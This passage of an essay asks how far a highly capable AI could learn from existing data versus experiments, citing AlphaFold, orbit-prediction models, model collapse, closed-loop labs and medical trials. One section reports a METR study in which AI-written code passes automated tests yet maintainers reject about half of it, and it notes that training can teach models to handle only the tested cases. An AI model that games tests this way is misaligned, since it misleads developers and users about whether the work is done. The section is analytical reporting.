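Some readers replied that he had concentrated on the fall and neglected the light. Shadows show where the light comes from, and drops of water on the apple bend it. A very able physicist might infer the laws of electromagnetism from the behaviour of light, and relativity from those laws. In the discussion under *That Alien Message*, one reader listed what a film of a falling rock might reveal, including the density of the air and the chemical composition of the rock. Another pointed out that a colour camera reduces the light at each point to three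 numbers, for red, green and blue. This loses the spectrum (the strength of the light at each wavelength), which a chemist would need.

Other readers questioned whether Newton's theory is simpler than general relativity, since Einstein's central equation is short and a mind used to curved geometry might find it more natural. titotal answered that a constant downward pull is a simpler account of an apple in a room than either theory. He later granted that general relativity may well be the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew. That included electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, whereas the machine has only three pictures.

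titotal seems right that the machine could not conclude that general relativity is true. Yudkowsky claimed only that it would consider the theory, but in one sense this is too easy. A Solomonoff learner gives some weight to every computable theory before it sees anything, so it is already "considering" general relativity when the apple is still on the tree. As Yudkowsky notes, the mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the necessary geometry before Einstein had a use for it. The idea would come mostly from mathematics, and the apple would add little.

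A more useful version of the claim is that a very able reasoner could put the right theory on a short list. If the list had 1,000 theories, ten experiments could be enough to find the right one, provided each ruled out half the remaining theories. This would support the view that such a reasoner needs far fewer experiments than people do, though the reasoner would still need some.

### Causes that data cannot tell apart

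Better reasoning cannot help when two explanations predict exactly the same data. The true explanation is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would single that explanation out. For example, a learner cannot work out the strength of gravity from a film of a falling apple without some other clue to the apple's size. If the apple were twice as wide, twice as far from the camera and falling twice as fast under gravity twice as strong, every frame would look the same (ignoring air resistance).

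The same problem affects cause and effect. Suppose a survey measures how much people exercise, X, and how good their mood is, Y. Both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Perhaps exercise improves mood:

$$Y = 0.6X + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is Gaussian with a variance of 0.64. Or perhaps a good mood makes people exercise:

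$$X = 0.6Y + \text{noise}$$

with noise of the same size. Either way, both variances are 1 (0.36 + 0.64) and the correlation is 0.6. Those numbers and the averages are all there is to know about a pair of Gaussian variables, so the two explanations fit any survey equally well. Asking another billion people would not help. Nor would Solomonoff's weights, because each new answer favours both explanations equally, and the learner would keep whatever preference it started with.

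Researchers can break the tie with an intervention, for example by picking people at random and having them all exercise at the level X = 2, whatever their mood.

| What is really going on | Average mood when researchers set X to 2 |
|---|---|
| Exercise improves mood | 1.2 |
| Mood affects exercise | 0 |
| Good health improves both | 0 |

With 25 people, chance would typically shift the average by 0.2 or less, so the researchers could easily tell 1.2 from 0. To separate the last two explanations, they would have to change people's moods and see whether those people exercised more.

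The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided questions into three levels: what goes with what, what would happen if somebody changed something, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had been different. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every system of causes, complete knowledge at one level does not settle all the questions at the levels above.

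A learner can sometimes infer causes from observations by making assumptions. If the relation between exercise and mood is a straight line, the noise is not Gaussian, and nothing else affects both, then the data show which is the cause, because the shape of the scatter differs between the two directions. A better statistician could therefore learn more from the same survey than someone who looked only at the correlation, provided somebody knows that the assumptions hold.

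Data already at hand also include the results of past experiments. A model trained on reports of a thousand clinical trials has learned what happened when doctors intervened, without treating anyone itself. The theorem is a more serious obstacle when nobody has tried the intervention or one similar enough to substitute for it.

### Forecasts that errors overtake

A learner that knows the right laws may still be unable to predict what will happen. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If an error of size ε doubles every day, then after t days it is

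$$\varepsilon \times 2^{t}$$

and the forecast fails once this exceeds some tolerable error E, which happens after log₂(E/ε) days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds log₂(1,000), or about ten days. A million times more accurately adds about twenty. Intelligence can help to design better instruments and make fuller use of their readings, but each extra ten days demands another thousandfold improvement.

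The weather may be worse than this, because small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones. Suppose that halving the distance between weather stations adds half a day to a forecast, halving it again adds a quarter, and so on. Then even an infinitely dense network would add only one day in total:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 1$$

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, no matter how much measurements improve.

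Chaos mainly prevents detailed long-range predictions. Forecasters can't tell whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but they can predict that July will be warmer than January. The laws governing a chaotic system can also be easy to discover. Lorenz's best-known system consists of three short equations.

### What protein sequences had recorded

AlphaFold is the best example of how much unused information existing data can hold. A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Physicists have known the relevant laws for about a century, but they cannot solve the equations exactly for a molecule that large. Writing down the quantum state of just 28 electrons on a grid with ten points per side would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.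 Approximate simulations of folding are possible but slow.

Evolution left a record that makes much of this calculation unnecessary. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape and a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together over millions of years.

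Suppose biologists compare 1,000 versions of a protein. Half have a bulky amino acid at position 30, and half have a small one at position 95. If the positions were unrelated, about 250 versions would have both, and chance would typically shift this number by about 8. If 400 have both, the two positions may well be touching, even if they are far apart along the chain.

The inference can go wrong. Many of the versions may have inherited the same pair from a common ancestor, so 1,000 versions can contain much less evidence than 1,000 independent cases. Two positions can also change together because both touch a third. Biologists had been using these correlations to predict contacts for years before AlphaFold 2 in 2020. AlphaFold's advantage was how well it combined them with everything else it had learned.

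Much of what AlphaFold 2 learned came from laboratory experiments. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 and by then held about 170,000 structures. Researchers had found these mostly by firing X-rays at crystallised proteins, and a single structure could take months or years. Even at one month each, the archive would represent about 14,000 years of work.

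AlphaFold 2 needed both known protein structures and related sequences. A list of touching positions inferred from sequences fits a protein and its mirror image equally well, because reflecting a shape leaves every distance unchanged. A learner needs some knowledge of the chemistry of real proteins to choose between them. AlphaFold 2 became much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

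Scientists disagree about whether AlphaFold learned any physics. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 candidate structures for proteins, some nearly right and some badly wrong, but no related sequences. Its confidence was a good guide to which candidates were accurate. They suggested that it had learned something like the energy of a folded protein, which is lowest in the natural shape, and that it uses related sequences to find roughly where to look for that shape.

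Later tests were less favourable. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how small molecules attach to proteins. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill studied a protein with a pocket that holds ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy. They replaced the amino acids that grip the ATP with ones that could not, but AlphaFold 3 and similar programs still put the ATP in the pocket. The programs seem to have memorised where ATP usually goes in proteins of this type, which is consistent with a shortcut. Perhaps AlphaFold has learned an approximation to the physics that works for proteins similar to those in the archive but fails for those that natural selection would have eliminated.

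AlphaFold can predict the structures of many proteins without new experiments, but it depends on a great many earlier ones. Laboratories determined the structures it was trained on, and natural selection in effect tested the protein sequences in living things.

### Predicting Brahe's notebook

Nate Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a machine trained only to predict what people write could learn more than the writers knew. Their example, in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, is an AI trained on texts up to 1601 that has to predict every position of Mars that Tycho Brahe recorded in his journal. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but gradient descent would strengthen any part of the AI that could work out when Mars would appear to reverse direction in the sky. To predict Brahe's entries well, the AI would have to understand the planets better than he did.

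This example suggests that an AI trained to imitate people can learn things that people don't already know, because the notebook contains facts about Mars that its author could not explain. How much the AI would learn is less clear. Training rewards better predictions only until their errors are as small as those in Brahe's measurements, which were typically an arcminute or two. The measurements were accurate enough for Kepler to reject a theory of Mars that was wrong by eight arcminutes and go on to find the ellipse. They might not have been accurate enough to favour Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses, because the planets pull on each other only weakly and the two would have predicted nearly the same positions over the two decades that Brahe observed Mars.

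The experiment by Vafa and colleagues comes closest to testing this idea. Their model predicted orbits almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict forces, its outputs implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. In a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky cite this kind of result as a sign that current models can't quite infer the underlying laws from data yet.

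Missing information does not fully explain the failure. The force on a planet depends on its mass, and its orbit around a much heavier star reveals little about that mass. But Vafa and colleagues gave the model two of the true forces from each solar system in the test. Because the masses stay the same along an orbit, a learner that knew the law could have used either force and the distances to work out all the others. Simplifying the task did not help either. When the researchers trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, the law they extracted had force falling exponentially with distance and depending on only one of the masses.

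To test more broadly what the model had learned, they also retrained it separately on 100 small sets of examples, each based on a different simple quantity calculated from the planets' true masses, positions and velocities. A model that represented orbits in Newton's terms should give similar answers for new orbits whenever the planets' true states were similar. This model often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for states that were almost the same.

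An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why. Vafa and colleagues took networks that could predict legal moves from a list of the moves so far, and trained them to reconstruct the board. The networks often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. The networks had learned as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

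Newton's law may have been just as unnecessary for the orbit model's predictions. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other and calculated each path from Kepler's equation, so the orbits were exact ellipses and training would not have rewarded the model for learning more than that. The result is therefore good evidence that accurate prediction does not have to lead to the underlying law, but weaker evidence that such a model could not find the law if its predictions depended on it. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explains that his team asked only whether AI has made the leap so far, not whether it can.

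Liu and colleagues trace part of the original failure to the bins that Vafa's team used for positions. The network had no built-in information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it only partly learned this. As a result, its internal representation of a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud, and it could not calculate distances reliably. After Liu's team corrected this, the network still learned only ellipses until they limited its input to two past positions, which led it to encode the force.

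The restriction worked because of how Newton's law predicts motion. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_t\rVert^3}\,\mathbf{r}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of the star's gravity. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network can do little except calculate the last term. This works only if every star has the same mass M, as in Liu's data. In Vafa's data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, and a star's mass can't be calculated from two positions, so the same restriction would probably not have worked.

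People also supplied the crucial idea that the future depends only on the immediate past. In earlier work cited by Vafa's team, Lemos and colleagues used a network with Newton's laws of motion built in to recover his law of gravity from real observations of the solar system. A learner that starts with the right assumptions can therefore infer the law of gravity from existing data. An undiscovered law is harder to infer because nobody yet knows which assumptions are the right ones.

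A language model can at least try out assumptions it has read about. Panchekha describes on his blog how a model worked through a table of unlabelled measurements. It suggested that the points might be the corners of a moving triangle, then tried circles with different centres, which he compares to Ptolemy's model of the planets.

Kepler needed remarkably few numbers for one of his laws. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* describes him as fitting a curve to six data points, one for each planet then known. If T is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance, in multiples of the Earth's, then

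$$T^2 = a^3$$

Kepler found that the square of a planet's orbital period in years equals the cube of its average distance from the Sun in astronomical units. For Mars, 1.88² and 1.52³ are both about 3.5. Many other curves pass through the points for the six planets known at the time, but this one is simple, and it turned out to be right.

A simple formula can fit the known data and still fail on new data. In the eighteenth century, astronomers found another simple formula, the Titius–Bode law, which gave the distances of the same six planets from the Sun. It also predicted the distance of Uranus before anyone had discovered it. But it put Neptune, which was discovered later, at 38.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, when the true figure is 30.1.

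## When learning needs feedback from the world

Kepler found his curve in observations that other people had already made. In many fields the observations don't exist yet, so a researcher has to run an experiment and wait for the result. Suppose thinking takes 40% of a project and experiments take the other 60%. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the project takes

$$0.6 + \frac{0.4}{1000} = 0.6004$$

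of its original time, so it runs only about 1.7 times faster. In general, if thinking takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even instant thinking would barely improve on the 1.7-fold speedup here. With the increase in thinking speed assumed earlier, a project that was 99% thinking would run about 91 times faster. Pure mathematics may be close to 99% thinking, but a study of ageing in monkeys is mostly waiting for the animals to age.

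### Can thought replace tests?

Soares and Yudkowsky accept this arithmetic but deny that the 60% is fixed. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that better thinking can also reduce the time spent on tests. The project above would have to cut its testing time to a sixth to run ten times faster, and to about a sixtieth to run a hundred times faster.

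They suggest that a good reasoner might find the answer in old observations, invent a faster test, or replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If each quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority of 25 tests is right about 98% of the time. As with the faint cues in photographs, this requires the errors to be independent. Tests that all use the same strain of cells would share any error caused by differences between those cells and a patient's.

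A reasoner can also combine tests and work out the individual results afterwards. Suppose exactly one of eight blood samples contains a virus. A laboratory could label the samples 0 to 7 as three-digit binary numbers. It would mix drops from every sample whose first digit is 1, test the mixture, and do the same for the second and third digits. A positive result means the infected sample has a 1 in that position, and a negative result means it has a 0, so the three results together identify the sample. The laboratory needs three tests instead of eight and can run them all at once, but it still has to wait as long as one test takes.

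That remaining delay matters because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If a project needs ten month-long rounds of experiments, it takes ten months no matter how many tests run at once. A better reasoner might need only three rounds, but it would still wait three months.

Soares and Yudkowsky cite the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the full sequence of human DNA, as an example of people working around bottlenecks. They say planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, and that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Those are modest savings of 13% of the time and 10% of the money. About 8% of the genome remained unread until 2022.

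The later fall in cost is better evidence for their view. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* puts the price of sequencing one human genome at $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021, more than a 140,000-fold drop. Sequencing was well suited to getting cheaper because machines can read millions of DNA fragments at once. Understanding the sequence has gone more slowly. McCarty notes that even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows.

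Their other main case is general relativity. They say that eight years passed before astronomers tested the theory on new data, by photographing the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse. In their view, the wait did not hold up science because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. The eight-year figure is misleading because it runs from 1911, when Einstein predicted half the correct amount of bending. He did not complete the theory until 1915. Astronomers tried to measure the bending in 1912 and 1914, but bad weather and the outbreak of war prevented them. If they had succeeded, they would have found that the 1911 prediction was wrong.

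The 1919 results also agreed with the theory less precisely than Soares and Yudkowsky suggest. Two telescopes gave 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds, on either side of Einstein's prediction of 1.75. A third gave about 0.9, which the astronomers discounted because its images were poor.

Their point about Mercury is stronger. Scientists often distrust a theory's success with old data, because its author may have adjusted it to fit. But general relativity had no number that Einstein could have adjusted to get Mercury right, so the old observations were good evidence. A reasoner who knew those observations could have been fairly confident of the theory before the eclipse, but would still have depended on the many astronomers who had carefully timed Mercury's movements.

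Soares and Yudkowsky also suggest that one can sometimes skip a test by building something that works whichever theory is right. They say that engineers gave the GPS satellites two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. More precisely, a test satellite launched in 1977 carried a clock with a correction that controllers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then switched the correction on. Because the engineers had prepared for both outcomes, they could launch before measuring the effect, but they still measured it afterwards.

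### Practising in a simulator

Robots can do much of their practice in a simulator, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies can train at once. But a simulator never matches the real world exactly. Suppose a robot learns in simulation to push a box that weighs 10 newtons across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5. Any push above 5 newtons moves the box, so the robot may learn to always push with 5.5. If the real floor has a coefficient of 0.6, moving the box takes more than 6 newtons, and the robot's push will fail.

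Engineers therefore vary the physics during training, a method called domain randomisation. In each practice run, the simulator picks a different friction, weight, motor strength or delay. Training looks for the network parameters θ that do best on average:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\,[\,R(\theta,\xi)\,]$$

Here ξ is one setting of the physics, P is the range of settings the engineers chose, and R is the reward. If friction varies from 0.3 to 0.7, a fixed push of 5.5 newtons will often fail. A network with a memory of recent events does better by pushing, observing whether the box moves, and pushing harder if it doesn't. It can then cope with a new, real floor, provided the floor is similar enough to those in training.

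In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The hand solved the real cube in 60% of attempts from an average scramble and 20% from the hardest ones. A standard program calculated which faces to turn, so the hand learned only how to turn them.

Later work often adds real data to correct the simulator. In *ASAP*, Tairan He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to copy athletic movements such as jumps. They then recorded the real robot's movements and trained a second network to correct the difference between the recordings and the simulation. After more practice in the corrected simulator, the robot followed the movements more accurately. The most useful data were hard to collect, even for a machine built from known parts. Making the recordings overheated the motors and damaged two robots, so the researchers had to limit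 the correction on the real robot to its ankles.

In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, on the site Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee argues that a good simulator itself requires a lot of real-world data. His main example is Waymo, which makes self-driving cars. By 2021 its software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads, which Waymo used to check and improve the simulator. The software still had trouble following directions from police officers, whose gestures are hard to simulate because they depend on what the officers are thinking.

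Some of Lee's examples are now out of date. He wrote that Waymo did not carry passengers on freeways without a driver, but it began doing so in November 2025. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator based on Genie 3, a DeepMind model that can generate scenes Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado. So a company doesn't have to record every situation itself. But Genie 3 learned from large amounts of video of the real world, and people still have to compare a generated scene with a real one to know whether it is realistic.

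Lee makes a more general argument about rockets. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to decide what to leave out. To decide well, they need to know how rockets fail. But if they already know about a possible failure, they can usually avoid it without the simulator. If they don't know about it, they are likely to leave its cause out of the simulation.

This seems too strong as a general rule, because a simulator can reveal consequences that its designers did not foresee. If it treats fuel as a moving liquid, it may show the fuel sloshing and pushing the rocket off course even though nobody had thought of that, but it can never show this if it treats fuel as a fixed weight. So simulation works best where people know the basic laws and have enough computing power to calculate their effects. Lee's other example is an invasion of Taiwan, which would depend on facts that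 calculation can't supply, such as soldiers' morale and weapons that one side has kept secret.

### Training on a model's own output

A model can also generate its own training data without a simulator, but this tends to lose information if there is no outside check. Suppose a list contains ten people's heights, all different. A simple "model" of the list produces a new one by picking ten heights from it at random, with repeats allowed. On average, about six and a half of the original ten heights appear in the new list. The next list is drawn from that one, so a height that has disappeared can't come back.

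The variance, which measures how spread out the heights are, shrinks by an average factor of

$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

in each round, where n is the length of the list. With ten heights, 35% of the variance is left on average after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. Eventually, every height in the list is the same. Larger samples lose variety more slowly, but they still tend to lose rare items first. A phrase that appears in 1% of sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100.

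Language models can get worse when they are trained on text written by earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Given a prompt about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

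The list of heights behaves in a similar way. If each pick has an even chance of coming from the original list or the latest one, the variance settles at about 87% of its original value, because heights that disappear can return. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when developers keep all the real data and add each generation's output to it. For a simple kind of statistical model, they proved that the error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old. If the data accumulate, it never exceeds

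$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times its value in the first generation. They found similar results in experiments with language models and image generators. Collapse is therefore not a serious threat to developers who keep their real data.

But a model can avoid collapse without learning anything new. Copying the list of heights can never reveal the height of an eleventh person. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof could improve by training on their own output because they could check it, the first against the rules of Go and the second with a proof checker. Without such a check, a model can rearrange what it knows and perhaps derive consequences it had missed, but it has no reliable way to identify its mistaken beliefs about the world.

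### Passing the tests without doing the job

Even an automatic check can mislead a learner if it measures the wrong thing. A program can pass all its tests and still be unusable, for example because it breaks something nobody tested.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the problem set that Reed mentions. It hired four maintainers of three software projects in the set to review 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the automatic tests. METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted, and did not tell the reviewers who or what had written each change.

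The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so their judgments were inconsistent or their standards had changed. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the software or did not solve the problem.

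The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and try again, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came out in September 2025, and later models may do better. OpenAI describes the opposite fault, in which a test is so specific to one solution that it rejects other correct ones. In METR's sample, this affected only one of the 27 problems checked for it.

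A test score is a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal. Suppose a program's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both vary equally from program to program. If both follow a bell curve, a program that scores 4 points above average will on average be only 2 points better in quality, because on average half of its lead comes from the error. As Goodhart's law suggests, training can make this worse if a model can increase the error more easily than the quality, for example by writing code that handles only the tested cases. METR did not test whether such training caused the gap it found. But a developer who looked only at the automatic scores would not have known about the gap, and measuring it required people who use and maintain the software.

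### Letting AI choose the experiments

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where checking is fast. The company nevertheless tried its models on designing binders, which can only be checked in a laboratory. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, and many drugs work in this way. Two of the models designed binders for 15 targets, and pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that outside companies tested the designs and found that they succeeded for 14.

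Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) were working binders, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. The models chose where on each target to bind and which designs to submit. People supplied existing design programs, computing power and a protocol of about 16,000 words, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* puts the computing at up to 12,500 processor-hours in a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 advanced chips running continuously.

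In a closed loop, the results of each round of experiments determine what the next round tests. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested the binders, describes such a loop for biology as the next phase. Other laboratories have already run closed loops for narrower problems.

Zhen Zhang and colleagues at MIT (2025) used a system called CRESt to look for a better fuel-cell catalyst, a material that speeds up the reaction that produces electricity. CRESt used published papers to predict which recipes were promising, robots made and tested them, and the results improved its next predictions. Over three months it tried more than 900 recipes and ran about 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best recipe combined eight elements and produced 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Even in steps of 10%, the proportions of eight elements can be varied to give 19,448 recipes, so it mattered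 which ones were tested. People set the goal, built the equipment and did most of the troubleshooting.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger loop, in which the model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of producing a gram of the protein was 40% below the best earlier result. People prepared and loaded the chemicals, improved the procedures and supervised the equipment. The study covered only one protein and one production system, and both companies had a commercial interest in its success.

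These loops used the kind of grounded reward that Silver and Sutton recommend, but under conditions that many laboratories lack. Each test was quick, a machine could carry it out, and the result was a number. Thousands of tests could run at once, so the biology project had to wait for results only six times.

Much laboratory work is less predictable. McCarty quotes the scientist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with the reaction. Rodriques points out that a robot would have to notice an oily film on a dish that should have none. An AI that saw only the final measurements might conclude that the idea was wrong, when the equipment was at fault.

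### The enzyme system of September 2026

Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in 2026 and announced its first discovery on 23 September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

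About 950 copies of Claude searched for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and selected 20 for a closer look. One copy noticed a row of short, repeated DNA sequences beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a neighbouring protein as parts of a larger system, which Anthropic named ART.

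The first evidence about what the repeats do also came from existing data. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes a 2022 experiment in which other researchers recorded the RNA produced while one of these viruses infected bacteria. Anthropic's team found in those data that the repeats produced many small RNAs. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs there too. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, or what the system does for the virus. People carried out all the laboratory work, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the results.

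Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had recently completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 experiment. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

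Mestre doesn't claim to have proof that his work reached the model. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says the search more likely relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic suggested. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI is very good at this sort of search when experts direct it. Research groups also often reach the same result independently.

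If Mestre's account of his own work is accurate, people had already reached the finding from data that anyone could have analysed. The case would be evidence that AI can search faster than people, since Anthropic says the same analysis would take an expert weeks or months, but not that it can find things people can't. Even the evidence about speed would be weaker if his drafts or the scientists' instructions had guided the search. Publishing the full instructions and the record of what each copy of Claude did would help show how much direction it had. Finding out what ART does will still take more laboratory work.

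### Why medicine is slowest

Medicine combines most of these difficulties. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, but human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Transformer, a publication about AI, contrasts cancer with the protein structures that AlphaFold learned to predict. A large, consistent archive of protein structures already existed, whereas cancer is more than 200 diseases that affect many kinds of cells and several organs at once. Researchers have not recorded most of what happens in these diseases. Measuring a cell's contents usually kills it, so they can't measure the same cell again to see how it has changed.

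Simulation doesn't yet fill this gap. Meteorologists have equations for the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable set for the body. McCarty says biologists can't even reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*. A simulated patient would therefore contain many guesses, and Kelly's objection to simulated cells would apply to it even more strongly.

Even without paperwork, a trial of whether a drug keeps cancer away for five years can't finish until five years after the last patient is treated. A more effective drug reduces the number of patients needed, but not this wait. If half of patients normally relapse within five years, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that reduces the relapse rate to 45%. If the drug reduces it to 25%, 55 per group are enough.

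A trial can also detect the benefit of a very good drug sooner. If the risk of relapse is the same every year, about 13% of untreated patients and 6% of those on the better drug relapse in the first year. A trial with about 240 patients per group would probably detect this difference after one year. So Amodei is right that better drugs could make trials faster. But a one-year trial would not show whether the benefit lasts, or whether the drug causes harm in the fourth year.

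Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring a biomarker, such as the size of a tumour or the level of a protein in the blood, instead of survival. But a drug can improve a biomarker without helping patients, just as software can pass automatic tests and still be faulty. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. A large trial then found that the drugs increased deaths. Transformer points out that AI might help to find better biomarkers, but that validating them would require data from human trials, which would still run at their current pace. Once researchers have validated a biomarker, later trials of similar drugs can be much shorter, so progress may be slowest at the start.

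### When a learner has to act

An experiment is useful only if its possible results would lead to different decisions. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure that treatment A is better than treatment B for a patient, and choosing the worse one would cost the patient ten years of life. Without more information, the doctor picks A and expects to lose an average of

$$(1 - 0.6) \times 10 = 4$$

years to mistakes. A perfect test would be worth up to four years of life per patient. If a careful study of old records could make the doctor 99% sure, a test would be worth only about five weeks. The doctor might then reasonably skip it.

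But if healthier patients have always received A, the records may fit both possibilities equally well, as the survey of exercise and mood did. More thought would then leave the doctor at 60%, and only an experiment could help. Learning from the world is necessary here because the existing evidence can't separate the possibilities, they call for different actions, and a mistake would do more harm than the test.

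Feedback from the world is also indispensable when a learner trains against a proxy, because training itself can break the link between the score and the goal. Checking that link once is therefore not enough. After a model learns to pass one set of tests, for example, its developer has to ask users again whether the programs it writes are any good.

Sometimes the fact to be learned does not exist yet. Reed makes this argument about customers' choices, and it also applies to living things. Flu viruses mutate, so last year's samples can't show which mutations have occurred since. A good model might predict the likely ones and help health workers decide where to look for them, but the makers of next winter's vaccine still need samples from people who have caught this year's flu.

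## Whether people can understand what machines have learned

People may be able to learn what a machine has found even when they can't learn it the same way, as ophthalmologists did with the signs of a person's sex in the retina. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million practice games, far more than a person could play, but anyone can replay a game it won and try to work out why its moves were good. How often this works probably depends on how closely a machine's concepts resemble the ones people already have.

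### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet its network contains many ideas from human chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for them with probes, which are simple formulas for reading a concept off the numbers inside a network. If z is the list of numbers that one layer produces for a position, the probe calculates

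$$w \cdot z + b$$

Using up to 100,000 positions from human games, the researchers adjusted w and b until the result matched a human concept, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They then tested each probe on new positions. The probes generally did badly on an untrained network, so their success after training reflected something AlphaZero had learned.

Many concepts became readable in the network after about 32,000 of the million training steps. After 128,000 steps, its piece values were similar to those in chess books, with a queen worth about nine pawns.

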